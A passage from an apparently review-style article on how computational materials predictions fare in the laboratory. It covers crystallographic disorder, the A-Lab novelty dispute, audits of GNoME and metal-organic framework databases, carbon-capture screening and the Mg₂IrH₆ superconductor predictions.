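where E is the energy, T is the temperature and S is the entropy, which grows with the number of possible arrangements. If two elements randomly share sites in equal numbers, the entropy is k ln 2 per shared site, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 meV per kelvin. Half of the atoms in Hf₂MoIr would be on shared sites, so mixing lowers the free energy by

½ × 0.0862 × 0.693 ≈ 0.030 meV/atom for every kelvin

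At 1,000 °C (1,273 K), this comes to 38 meV/atom. The ordered crystal is more stable at that temperature only if its energy is more than 38 meV/atom below the mixed crystal's. (This ignores atomic vibrations and assumes perfectly random mixing, while real alloys often keep some local order.) In OQMD, the ordered crystal is only 12 meV/atom below the hull, so the neglected term is about three times the margin that made the compound look stable. After a week at 1,000 °C, the sample still showed no sign of order between molybdenum and iridium.

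The hull omits this effect because the entropy term vanishes at absolute zero and the disordered crystal is not among the structures being compared. Density functional theory needs a definite element at every position, so it cannot handle a site that is half molybdenum and half iridium. Researchers can approximate a disordered crystal by calculating many large blocks with different arrangements, but *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) explains that this takes too much computing for large-scale searches.

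Cooling a disordered sample does not always produce the ordered crystal, even if that crystal is the stable form at room temperature. The atoms have to swap places to become ordered, and they do so very slowly in a cool solid. For Hf₂MoIr and Sc₃Pd₂Cu, the order may be stable only at temperatures where the atoms hardly move, it may take more than a week to develop, or it may never be stable.

Disorder doesn't explain the 11 targets that separated into other phases. Some of these may have failed because the calculated energies were inaccurate or the database lacked a more stable competing phase. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are below the hull in one and above it in another. For Ti₂Pt₈Si and Ti₂Pt₈Ge, the values in OQMD and Alexandria differ by about 100 meV/atom.

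### Estimating disorder from a chemical formula

Disorder is common in real materials. Jakob and colleagues examined about 220,000 experimental structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database and found some form of disorder in 47%. Chemically similar elements, such as the rare earth metals, often share sites, while positive and negative ions almost never do.

The researchers used these patterns to train a classifier that needs only a compound's formula. It represents each element by a list of numbers that describe its chemical character, weighted by the element's share of the compound. A neural network processes the elements one after another and returns the probability that at least two of them share a site. The classifier was right for 90% of crystals held back from training, compared with 75% for a simpler method based on how often each pair of elements mixes and 65% for calling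 every crystal ordered.

Jakob and colleagues then applied the classifier to whole databases. They estimate that 39 to 47% of the Materials Project's compounds without an experimental counterpart are likely to be disordered. For GNoME, a database of crystals predicted by Google DeepMind, they estimate 80 to 84%. The lower end of each range includes only compounds with a predicted probability of disorder above 70%, and the upper end includes all those above 50%.

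GNoME's figure is high partly because many of its compounds contain four or more elements, which gives more opportunities for mixing. The project's search method probably contributed too, because it focused on compositions missing from earlier computational databases, which hold only ordered structures. If chemists have made a compound only in disordered form, it can be missing from these databases, and a hypothetical ordered version then looks like a discovery.

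The GNoME estimate is quite uncertain because GNoME's compositions differ so much from the classifier's training data. The classifier also cannot predict which elements will share a site. It covers only one kind of disorder, so the estimate may be too low.

### A filter that fits the 34 results

In Di Gianluca and colleagues' experiment, the classifier gave 14 of the 34 targets a disorder probability above 50%. None of these 14 demonstrably formed the predicted structure, and nine formed a disordered version of it.

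The team found a stronger pattern by combining three criteria: a disorder probability below 20%, an energy below the OQMD hull, and a dynamically stable structure. A structure is dynamically unstable if slightly displacing its atoms lowers its energy, so that they move away from their predicted positions. The team checked this with a learned model of the forces between atoms. Eight of the 11 targets that met all three criteria formed, and none of the other 23 did.

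If the criteria had nothing to do with the outcome, the chance that all eight successes would be among a given set of 11 targets is about one in 110,000. However, the team found the criteria by studying the same 34 results. With several properties and many possible cutoffs, some combination will fit a small set of results well. The disorder probability of ZrPt₅Si, one of the three new compounds, rounds to 20%, so a slightly stricter cutoff would have excluded it.

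All three criteria have a plausible physical basis, so the filter probably contains useful information. Its success rate on new targets is much less certain. Eight out of 11 is 73%, but this result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 39 to 94%, even if the filter had been chosen in advance. Chemists already knew how to make three of the eight successful compounds, and without those three, the rate is five out of eight. The three ambiguous compounds all have disorder probabilities above 50%, so if they are actually ordered, the filter rejected three correct predictions.

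A fair test would apply the filter to a new list and then try to make both the compounds it accepts and some that it rejects.

### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known synthesis campaign took place at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. All the targets were on or within 10 meV/atom of the Materials Project's hull. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays, and other software identified what had formed. If less than half of a sample was the target, the system tried another recipe.

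Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. They give the most detail on 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including two that people had helped to make. A sample can have more than one problem:

| Problem | Samples, out of 36 |
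|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel have separate sites, which would produce an extra X-ray line at about 21°. The measured pattern has no such line. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure and can mix in any proportion, and the size of the repeating unit changes almost linearly with the mixture. Its edge is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. A mixture of three parts to one should have an edge of

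0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 ≈ 4.203

which is what the A-Lab team measured. The sample was therefore almost certainly an ordinary mixed oxide of a kind that chemists had studied for years.

Five other targets were ordered versions of lead-antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s. In one target, tin and antimony would have to occupy separate sites, but their atoms differ by only one electron, so X-rays could hardly show whether the two were separated.

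In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in 2026, Szymanski and colleagues write that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and found that 36 of 40 reported successes were correct and four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, and the count is now 36 of 57. (These are not the same 36 samples that Leeman and colleagues listed, which include the removed compound.)

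The corrected count defines success more loosely than Di Gianluca and colleagues do. It includes partly disordered versions of a target and samples with prominent by-products, provided that the pattern cannot be fitted satisfactorily without the target. Szymanski and colleagues argue that disordered versions should count because databases represent every compound as ordered, even those that may be partly disordered in practice. This is reasonable for testing whether a robotic laboratory can plan and carry out a synthesis. But it makes the count a poor test of whether the calculations predict new crystals, because a known disordered material then counts as confirmation of the ordered one.

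The correction settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. It is less clear what some of the samples contained. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they do not claim their fits are definitive. The A-Lab team had the original measurements, but X-rays alone cannot resolve cases where the elements scatter almost identically.

The failures are also hard to interpret, because a compound that one recipe fails to produce may form with another. Only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their targets. Of the 17 targets the lab never made, 11 involved slow reactions. After people reground the samples and heated them further, the team counted two more targets as formed, including Mg₃NiO₄.

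The team blamed errors in the calculations for three failures. Attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists make LaMnO₃ routinely, but the database lists it at 120 meV/atom above the hull. La₅Mn₅O₁₆ probably looked stable only because the calculation underestimated the stability of LaMnO₃.

### Why one chemical family did so well

The highest success rate came from a much narrower search, which Di Gianluca and colleagues compare with their own. In 2015 Gautier and colleagues considered 483 compounds with the formula ABX and 18 valence electrons (the outer electrons that take part in bonding), 400 of them previously unreported. They tried to make 16 that they predicted to be stable, and 15 formed in the predicted ordered structure. All 15 would meet Di Gianluca and colleagues' strict standard for success.

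Eighteen electrons are often just enough to fill the states that hold such a compound together without filling the ones that would weaken it. Chemists therefore already had a good idea of what makes these compounds stable, and 83 reported examples to compare that idea with. The search filled gaps in a known pattern, which is much safer than extrapolating to unfamiliar chemistry.

Gautier and colleagues also calculated the competing phases themselves. For each combination of elements, they included hypothetical phases modelled on known compounds with the same number of valence electrons, so they were less likely to miss a more stable phase.

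Their six purest products were at least 130 meV/atom below the hull. Bartel gives average errors of 34 to 90 meV/atom for such calculations, so a typical error would not have made these compounds unstable. The eight compounds that formed in the arc-melting experiment had a median margin of only about 25 meV/atom. Disorder was also less likely in the ABX family, where Jakob and colleagues' classifier gives 10 of the 15 products a probability of disorder below 20%. The search had all of these advantages at once, so it is unknown which mattered most.

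Calculating the competing phases separately for each combination of elements was not enough by itself. Narayan and colleagues did this in 2016 for sulfides and selenides, choosing combinations with no known ternary compound, and none of their 15 candidates formed. None of the 10 targets that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried from such combinations formed either. One possible explanation is that earlier chemists had tried some of these combinations, found nothing and published nothing. But nine of Di Gianluca's ten arc-melted targets also had a high disorder probability, so the lack of known ternary compounds may not be why they failed.

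In 2024 Montoya and colleagues looked for oxides in six systems and found new compounds in one, but not the ones they had predicted. In 2025 Walters and colleagues tried several substitutions in a sodium compound, and only one worked.

### Learned scores and generated crystals

*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) supplemented the hull with two models, one trained on compositions and the other on crystal structures, that predict whether chemists could make a compound. The researchers ranked 4.4 million calculated structures by the models' combined scores and, after further screening, tried to make 24 oxides. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be analysed. Of the other 16, seven contained the target, a success rate of 44%, and two contained a different structure of the same composition. Counting the lost samples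 as failures would reduce the success rate to 29%.

Six of the seven successful targets were already in the literature. The seventh appears to be Y₂MnFeO₆, whose predicted structure made up only 3.3% of the sample, alongside two known forms of the compound. This result would not have counted as a success under Di Gianluca and colleagues' rules, which require the target to be the largest phase.

MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft, produces new crystal structures instead of choosing from a list. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used it to generate crystals that strongly resist compression, and made one of them, TaCr₂O₆. They reported that tantalum and chromium shared sites in the sample, although the design had put them in separate sites. They also found that the material's resistance to compression was within 20% of the target.

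To check whether MatterGen's crystals were new, the team compared them with a reference set that included 117,652 disordered structures, using a method designed to match ordered and disordered versions of the same material. The check missed a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, which was in the reference set and which chemists had first reported in 1971. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) refitted the published X-ray data and found that 43% of the metal atoms were tantalum, which is closer to the 50% in the known oxide than to the 33% in the design.

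Nobody had reported the design's exact composition before, but tantalum and chromium oxides form this structure over a wide range of proportions, so the composition is a new point in a known series. Juelsholt argues that such a point is interesting only if its properties are unusually good. The sample's were not, since its resistance to compression was 169 gigapascals, lower than the known oxide's 181. His estimate of the composition is uncertain because he had to guess a correction for the measuring instrument.

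The results of the larger campaigns depend heavily on the definition of success:

| Campaign | Result | What counted as a success | New ordered compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 15 of 16 | Predicted ordered structure | 15 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 8 of 34 | Predicted structure or another ordered form, as the largest phase | 3 |
| Szymanski and colleagues, corrected | 36 of 57 | Target present, ordered or partly disordered | 0, according to Leeman and colleagues |
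| Prein and colleagues | 7 of 16 | Target present, even in small amounts | 1 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 0 of 15 | Predicted compound | 0 |

### Exploits or ordinary model error

The compounds that turned out disordered are exploits in one sense, since they looked stable partly because the calculations omitted an effect. But disorder is so common that a search with no tendency to pick out errors would also have found some of them. The important question is whether the searches selected compounds for which the calculations were unusually wrong.

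In the arc-melting experiment, the compounds that formed were generally further below the hull than those that did not, and large margins were also associated with success in Gautier and colleagues' work. The A-Lab team found no clear relationship in either direction. If the best scores came mainly from errors, the compounds furthest below the hull should have failed most often. The results look more like ordinary error, in which a better score is still somewhat better evidence that a compound will form.

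The hull also serves more as a threshold than a ranking. A database lists every compound that its calculations place on the hull, and most of the campaigns chose targets from such lists for reasons other than predicted stability, such as having the elements in stock. Many of the targets met the threshold by less than the typical error of the calculation, so a large number of failures is unsurprising.

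Searching for new compounds nevertheless raises the share of predictions whose ordered version does not form, because many ordered compounds that are easy to make are already known and so are left out. The arc-melting results are consistent with this. Excluding the eight targets that the team had screened for disorder, 14 samples formed an alloy or compound that was classed as either ordered or disordered, and 11 of these were disordered. However, the sample is small, and rapid cooling also favours disorder.

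Unexplored chemistry has a similar effect because competing compounds are missing from the comparison. A missing competitor can only make a candidate look more stable, so these errors don't cancel out. An, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, rechecked compounds that an automated search had reported as stable. Of the 603 left after removing duplicates, known compounds and some unreliable cases, only 298 remained stable against a fuller set of competitors. VBr₅, for example, had looked stable compared with the vanadium bromides in the Materials Project, but not compared with others that the same search had proposed.

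The clearest sign of exploitation comes from an early trial in which Prein and colleagues used only the model trained on compositions. They tried to make nine compounds, and none formed. Most were unrealistic forms of well-known compounds, and the model also tended to favour complicated arrangements of similar metals, which heat would normally scramble. The model trained only on structures favoured implausible chemistry, such as AsH₄F₇. Requiring a high score from both models removed many of these candidates.

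None of the campaigns used the same method to make a random sample of compounds from the same database for comparison, so we cannot calculate how many failures came from selection and how many would have occurred anyway.

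## Errors in materials databases and in predicted properties

The synthesis campaigns tested a few dozen compounds at a time, but the databases behind them hold hundreds of thousands. An audit can cover far more entries because it checks them against published structures and the rules of chemical bonding, without making the compounds. Audits of several large databases have found disguised versions of known compounds and structures that could not exist. Confirming that a material has the property that made it attractive requires a separate measurement.

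### GNoME's list of stable crystals

In November 2023 Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that GNoME had found 2.2 million crystal structures below the then-current convex hull. Almost 400,000 of these remained stable when they were also compared with one another. The announcement called the result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reports that GNoME had learned from crystals with at most four elements but also proposed some with five or six.

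Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two chemists with decades of experience making new compounds, judged DeepMind's predictions by three standards in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*. A predicted compound should be credible (somebody could make it) and novel (more than a trivial extension of a known compound), and there should be some evidence that it is useful. They read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries that DeepMind had published in detail, then drew ten at random from the full list of 384,870.

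| Entry | Objection |
|---|---|
| TbSmSeO₂ | Terbium and samarium have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they would almost certainly share sites |
| K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ | The structure is virtually identical to that of a known phosphate |
| TbSmF₃₀ | The metals cannot bind so much fluorine, and the predicted crystal contains whole fluorine molecules |
| AcPO₃ | Actinium is intensely radioactive, and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it |

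Actinium and five other scarce or highly radioactive elements appear in 41,667 entries, or 11% of the list. These entries are easy to remove by searching for the elements' symbols. Artificial order is much harder to remove, and Cheetham and Seshadri found signs of it throughout the list.

Their evidence comes from symmetry. When similar elements mix at random over the same sites, the average structure keeps the symmetry it would have if a single element filled those sites. Giving each element its own sites usually lowers the symmetry. Many crystals have a centre of symmetry, a point through which every atom has an identical partner on the opposite side. Among the 24 most common symmetry types in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, only one lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1% of the known structures. The four most common types in GNoME's list all lack one and account for about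 35% of the entries. These statistics cannot identify which entries are wrong, but they cover the whole list and are consistent with Jakob and colleagues' estimate that most GNoME compounds are likely to be disordered.

For each of the ten random entries, Cheetham and Seshadri found a known compound with essentially the same structure. One entry, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, matches Zr₄Ir₂N, which chemists reported in 1967, although its five elements make it look new. Hafnium and zirconium are almost identical chemically, and niobium would probably mix with them too. Counting these three as one metal gives 16 atoms of that metal, 8 of iridium and 4 of nitrogen, the same proportions as in Zr₄Ir₂N.

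Ten entries are a small sample. If 30% of the list had new structures, a random sample of ten would still miss all of them about 3% of the time. A known structure can also hold a new and worthwhile combination of elements. Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed by one such case, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, and considered GNoME's overall compositions credible. They complained that they had found no strikingly novel compound and no demonstrated use for any of the compounds.

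The few uses the announcement proposed involved solids that conduct lithium ions in batteries. Many of these solids contain elements such as tellurium or iodine, whose ions let lithium pass easily but tend to break down at battery voltages. A search for high conductivity that doesn't also require stability at those voltages will favour such compounds.

### Comparing predictions with what chemists have made

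Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, used a numerical measure of similarity instead of individual judgement. They sorted 167,500 experimental structures into families and calculated what share of later structures fell into families that already existed in 2010. The share was 60.6% for structures that experimenters reported after 2010 and 36.4% for a public sample of 5,000 GNoME structures.

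AI does not seem to be the reason for the gap. Unsynthesized structures from the Materials Project, most of them produced by conventional calculation, scored 35.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from GNoME's result. MatterGen's public sample was closer to the experimental share, at about 47%. The Alexandria database had the lowest share, about 24%, but that comparison is less fair because Nguyen and colleagues took only its predictions above the hull.

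These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier audit. Nguyen and colleagues designed their families so that an artificially ordered version of a known structure would usually stay in the same family as the original. If most GNoME entries resembled the ten that Cheetham and Seshadri sampled, most should have fallen into known families, yet nearly two-thirds did not. The samples differ, however, and DeepMind has not fully described how it chose the 5,000 public structures. The numerical measure may also separate structures that a chemist would consider related.

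Falling outside the known families is only weak evidence against a compound, since 39% of the later experimental structures did too. Chemists also tend to try variations on what has worked before, so the experimental record partly reflects their habits. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend their measure for deciding what to try first, not for predicting success.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, tried to estimate directly which predicted crystals chemists could make. They used two learned models, one based on a crystal's elements and symmetry and the other on its full structure. Failed syntheses rarely reach a database, so the team trained the models on compounds that chemists had made and a larger set whose status was unknown. Of 554,054 GNoME candidates, a longer list than the one audited in 2024, both models scored 92,310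 (17%) above 0.5.

Seventeen GNoME candidates matched structures that chemists had already made, which allowed a small test of the models. The models accepted 11 and rejected the other six. Four of the 17 are oxides of ruthenium and a rare earth metal, all with the same structure. The models accepted the holmium compound, which scored 0.51 for elements and symmetry, and rejected the dysprosium, thulium and lutetium compounds, which scored 0.47, 0.36 and 0.28.

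If the models accept 11 in 17 of the compounds that chemists could make, and no impossible ones, about 143,000 of the candidates are achievable rather than 92,310. But the models surely accept some impossible compounds too, which would lower the number. The estimate is therefore useful for choosing targets but is weak evidence of how many GNoME predictions are correct.

### How invalid structures reach the top of a ranking

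Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals in which carbon-based molecules link metal atoms or clusters. Some can take up large amounts of gas, and researchers screen databases of them by simulating how much carbon dioxide or methane each would hold. Many of these databases contain frameworks that chemists have already made, but the file describing a framework may still be wrong.

Tom Woo's group at the University of Ottawa measured how often this happens. *Alarming structural error rates in MOF databases used in data driven workflows* (2024) introduced a program called MOSAEC, which works out the electric charge each metal atom would need for the structure to make sense and flags impossible values. In a manual check against about 16,000 frameworks, it flagged erroneous structures with 95% accuracy. The group then ran it on 14 databases with more than 1.9 million frameworks in total. In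 most of the databases, more than 40% of the structures contained errors.

Missing hydrogen atoms are a typical error, because hydrogen scatters X-rays so weakly that crystallographers often cannot see it. *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026) describes an yttrium framework whose structure file shows two bare oxygen atoms on the metal where the real material has two water molecules. A water molecule is neutral, but a bare oxygen in this position counts as an ion with a charge of −2. The yttrium then has to balance four extra negative charges, so its apparent charge rises from +3 to +7, which is impossible because yttrium has only three outer electrons to give up.

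Software can also introduce wrong charges when it prepares a file for simulation. The pores of a freshly made framework usually contain leftover solvent, which the software deletes. Some pores also contain ions that balance the framework's charge. If such an ion is disordered in the crystal, its atoms may not match a formula on the software's list of ions, and the software deletes it along with the solvent. In one zinc framework, this deletion made the zinc appear to have a charge of +3 instead of +2.

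Errors in these files can spread to hypothetical frameworks, which software builds from pieces of known ones. If a piece is invalid, the framework will be too, even if the software assembles it perfectly. *Generalizable classification of crystal structure error types using graph attention networks* (Gibaldi, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the Ottawa group inspected a collection of these pieces by hand, 51% of the metal-containing ones and 13% of the organic ones were invalid.

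Such mistakes can raise or lower a framework's score. Deleting a charged molecule leaves more room for gas, for example, and a wrong charge can change how strongly the framework attracts carbon dioxide. The errors that raise the score are the ones that matter for a shortlist, as with the optimizer's curse. Let b be the share of invalid structures in the database, and suppose that an invalid structure is r times as likely as a valid one to reach the shortlist. The invalid share of the shortlist is then

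br / (br + 1 − b)

If 20% of a database's structures are invalid, and these are five times as likely to be shortlisted as valid ones (r = 5), they make up 56% of the shortlist.

Chung and Lah report that the Ottawa group re-examined the top candidates from eight recent screening studies and found 52% of them chemically invalid. This is a serious problem for anyone planning to make them, but it does not show that the rankings strongly favoured errors. The value of r would be about 1.6 if 40% of all the structures screened were invalid, and about 4 if 21% were, as in one of the cleaner databases of hypothetical frameworks. Calculating the real value requires the error rate among all the structures in the same eight studies.

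The error rate also depends on the test. The Ottawa group found severe errors in about 46% of the 2019 edition of CoRE, the most popular database of experimental frameworks. Chen and Manz had flagged about 25% of the same edition by looking for overlapping atoms, missing hydrogens and irregular bonds.

Removing bad files also excludes many real materials, some of which might be excellent. CoRE's 2025 edition classes 17,202 structures as ready for simulation and 23,635 as not ready, so a search limited to the first group ignores more than half of the frameworks. Repairing a file is better than discarding it, but an incorrect repair can add a new error, so the database's maintainers left doubtful files unrepaired.

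### Carbon capture from wet gas

*Identification of Metal–Organic Frameworks for near Practical Energy Limit CO2 Capture* (Kwon, Gibaldi and colleagues, 2025) repeated such a search on a database cleaned with MOSAEC, looking for frameworks that could remove carbon dioxide from the exhaust of power stations and steel plants. In the modeled process, exhaust flows through a column packed with the framework, which holds the carbon dioxide while most of the nitrogen passes through. Vacuum pumps then pull the carbon dioxide out. The score is the energy needed per tonne captured, provided the product is at least 95% pure and the process recovers at least 90% of the carbon dioxide.

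Scoring by energy already corrects an omission in many earlier searches, which ranked frameworks by how much gas they could hold. Mg-MOF-74 did well on that measure and became a leading candidate. But carbon dioxide is harder to remove from a framework that binds it tightly, and in process simulations Mg-MOF-74 needed more energy than two frameworks that hold less.

Simulating the process in detail for every framework would have taken too long, so Kwon and colleagues used a surrogate that was about 10,000 times faster. They expected the optimizer to find conditions for which the surrogate predicted impossibly low energies, so they kept the predicted energy from falling below a limit from earlier detailed simulations. Like WingBench's ceiling on lift-to-drag ratios, this limit does not remove every error. A framework that the surrogate badly overrates can still end up at the limit, among the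 best candidates.

Thousands of frameworks came within 4% of the limit in dry gas, but real exhaust contains water vapour, which competes with carbon dioxide for space in the pores. Kwon and colleagues first removed frameworks with exposed metal atoms, which bind water strongly, and those made of separate chains or sheets. They then simulated the rest at 40% relative humidity. To pass, a framework had to keep at least 90% of its dry uptake of carbon dioxide and take up no more water than carbon dioxide.

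| Carbon dioxide in the exhaust | Near the energy limit when dry | Simulated with water | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2,758 | 526 | 206 (39%) |
| 15% | 2,311 | 536 | 128 (24%) |
| 35% | 8,118 | 1,527 | 543 (36%) |

Between 61% and 76% of the frameworks therefore failed because of a single omitted effect, even after the team had removed those most likely to fail. The search still left more than a hundred candidates for each type of exhaust. The best tended to have narrow, straight channels, a feature chemists can look for in new frameworks.

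The energy these candidates could save depends on how well existing frameworks perform. IISERP-MOF2, the best framework from an earlier search, comes within 20% of the energy limit when the exhaust contains 10% carbon dioxide and within 2.5% when it contains 45%, so even a perfect framework could save little energy at the higher concentration.

The water results come from simulations that treat every framework as rigid and free of defects. Laboratory tests have confirmed predictions from another search, in which Boyd and colleagues screened more than 325,000 hypothetical frameworks for a pore shape that would keep attracting carbon dioxide in humid exhaust. Chemists made two of the predicted materials, and both performed as simulated, according to Chung and Lah. A search that accounts for water can evidently still find materials that work.

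### A predicted superconductor and its neighbours

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. Several hydrogen-rich compounds superconduct at up to about 250 kelvin, but only at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. Several groups therefore took notice when calculations suggested that Mg₂IrH₆ would superconduct at ordinary pressure, with a critical temperature somewhere between 65 and 170 kelvin.

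The most comprehensive search put Mg₂IrH₆ about 60 meV/atom above the hull, so nobody expected it to form directly. The plan was to make Mg₂IrH₇, which the same calculations put on the hull above 15 gigapascals (about 150,000 atmospheres), and then remove one hydrogen. *Synthesis of Mg2IrH5* (Hansen, Conway and colleagues, 2024) reports attempts to do this at pressures up to 28 gigapascals and temperatures from about 450 to 2,500 kelvin. Every attempt produced mainly Mg₂IrH₅, which does not superconduct.

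The team could hardly distinguish the three compounds with X-rays, because their metal atoms are arranged the same way. They identified the product by shining a laser on it and measuring how the bonds between iridium and hydrogen vibrated. The main vibration had a much higher frequency than calculated for Mg₂IrH₆ or Mg₂IrH₇, but it matched the frequency calculated for Mg₂IrH₅.

The likely omitted effect is disorder. Each iridium atom in Mg₂IrH₅ has six surrounding positions for hydrogen and only five hydrogens to fill them, so the gap can be in any of six places. This adds an entropy of k ln 6 for every eight atoms. At temperature T it lowers the free energy by

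(0.0862 × 1.79 / 8) × T ≈ 0.019 meV/atom for every kelvin

which comes to 5.8 meV/atom at room temperature and about 19 at 1,000 kelvin. Several competing compounds were within about 20 meV/atom of the hull, so this could have been enough to change which one formed.

Sinha, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *High-pressure stabilization of Mg2IrH7*, eventually overcame the effect by raising the pressure to about 40 gigapascals. This produced Mg₂IrH₇, which was an insulator, as predicted. When they released the pressure, it lost hydrogen below about 20 gigapascals and turned back into Mg₂IrH₅ without forming the compound they wanted.

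Mg₂IrH₆ may be so hard to make because it has one outer electron too many. The two magnesium atoms contribute four, the iridium nine and the hydrogens six, for a total of 19. Compounds of this kind are usually most stable with 18, which is what Mg₂IrH₅ has. But the same extra electron makes Mg₂IrH₆ a metal, which it must be to superconduct.

Mg₂RhH₆, a related compound with rhodium in place of iridium, allows a direct comparison of predicted and measured temperatures. Wu, Wang and colleagues made it by forcing extra hydrogen into Mg₂RhH₅, as they reported in 2026 in *Superconducting Hydride Mg2RhH6 Experimentally Achieved at Lower Pressure*.

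| Compound | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mg₂IrH₆ | Superconducts at 65–170 K at ordinary pressure | Not yet made |
| Mg₂IrH₇ | Stable above 15 gigapascals; insulator | Formed at about 40 gigapascals; insulator |
| Mg₂RhH₆ | Superconducts at 45–59 K; can persist at ordinary pressure | Superconducts at up to 29 K; breaks down below about 30 gigapascals |

The highest measured superconducting temperature for Mg₂RhH₆ is between 49% and 64% of the predictions. Some of the shortfall may come from the samples rather than the theory. One sample began to superconduct at 18 kelvin when first made and at 29 kelvin after five rounds of heating. Wu and colleagues attribute the increase to a more even distribution of hydrogen. They inferred the amount of hydrogen from the crystal's volume and vibrations, so the composition is not completely certain.

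The breakdown at low pressure is a bigger problem, because the appeal of these compounds was that they might work without high pressure. Mg₂RhH₆ was predicted to be metastable, meaning it might persist at ordinary pressure even though other compounds are more stable. The usual test for this, dynamic stability, covers only small displacements of the atoms, so it doesn't show whether hydrogen can leave the crystal at room temperature.

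The predictions were still useful. They led chemists to a superconductor that works at far lower pressure than the record-holders, although also at a much lower temperature. They also identified Mg₂IrH₅ and Mg₂IrH₇ as starting points, which each differ from the target by one hydrogen atom. Hansen and colleagues calculate that a hydrogen atom placed inside Mg₂IrH₅ would settle into the superconducting structure without an energy barrier. In *Prediction and synthesis of Mg4Pt3H6*, Lu, Hutcheon and colleagues report that chemists have made a predicted hydride from the same family and that it superconducts at ordinary pressure.

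### Errors that only an audit or only a laboratory can find

Making the yttrium framework would not have exposed the error in its file, because the chemists had already made it and the hydrogens were missing only from the file. The same applies to every wrong file for a framework that exists. Audits are also better than synthesis for judging novelty, since a compound can form exactly as predicted and still have been known for decades, as happened at the A-Lab. Only an audit can give an error rate for a whole database, because nobody could make hundreds of thousands of compounds.

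An audit of Mg₂IrH₆, on the other hand, would have found a sensible crystal with well-known relatives. A careful chemist might have worried about the nineteenth electron, but only an experiment showed that Mg₂IrH₅ forms instead. Experiments can reveal a competing compound or a weakness that nobody thought to check for. A failed attempt to make a compound is weaker evidence, since Mg₂IrH₇ did not form at 28 gigapascals but did at 40.

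Auditing programs also make mistakes that tests on real samples can correct. Some programs flagged Cu-BTC, one of the best-known metal-organic frameworks, because its exposed copper atoms have an unusual arrangement. In other cases, the published record doesn't give any auditor enough information. The file for one nickel framework includes hydrogen atoms that balance its charge, but those atoms may be absent, with charged molecules in the pores balancing the charge instead. Chung and Lah could not tell which from the file or the original paper, so finding out would require new measurements on the material.

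## How much of the gain survives correction, and what this says about AI used as a tool

Calculating what share of the gain survives correction requires a baseline, the optimizer's prediction and the result of a new search after the correction. Few studies report all three. An empty cell in the table means the study gives no figure.

| Design | Baseline | Claimed gain | Realized gain | Corrected gain | Surviving share |
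|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic gripper | Uniform grey layout | 68% less compliance | None (lacks working edges) | 67% | 99% |
| Optimized layout for GE's contest | Original bracket | 92% lighter | None (overstressed) | 71% and 82% | 77% and 89% |
| Solar structure | Flat panel | About 300% more energy | None (panels float) | 130% | 43% |
| Solar structure | Open cube | About 79% more energy | None (panels float) | 2.9% | 3.7% |
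| Stent | Original stent | 25% less strain | 14% | | |
| Single stent crown | Original crown | 4.8% less strain | 0.4% | | |
| Winner of GE's contest | Original bracket | 84% lighter | 84%, for the loads tested | | |
| Printed parts designed with their bead directions | Conventionally made parts | | | Up to 37% stiffer for their mass | |
| GE door bracket | Machined bracket | | About 10% lighter | | |

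The rows measure different things, so an average would be meaningless. The shares for GE's contest are rough, because other people designed the two corrected brackets. GE printed and loaded one of those brackets, but every other corrected gain listed with a surviving share is a calculation.

With an improved simulator, 57 of 86 robots crossed their obstacles, and 8 of 34 compounds tried in an arc furnace formed as ordered crystals. These pass rates don't measure how much better the successful designs were than a baseline.

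A large share of the gain can survive correction even when few candidates pass. Most of the porous frameworks that looked best for carbon capture failed once the simulations included water, but more than a hundred remained for each type of exhaust, and all of these had come within 4% of the energy limit in the dry simulations. If each candidate independently has a 24% chance of passing, an engineer who checks 20 has a 99.6% chance of finding at least one that passes.

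### How the baseline changes the result

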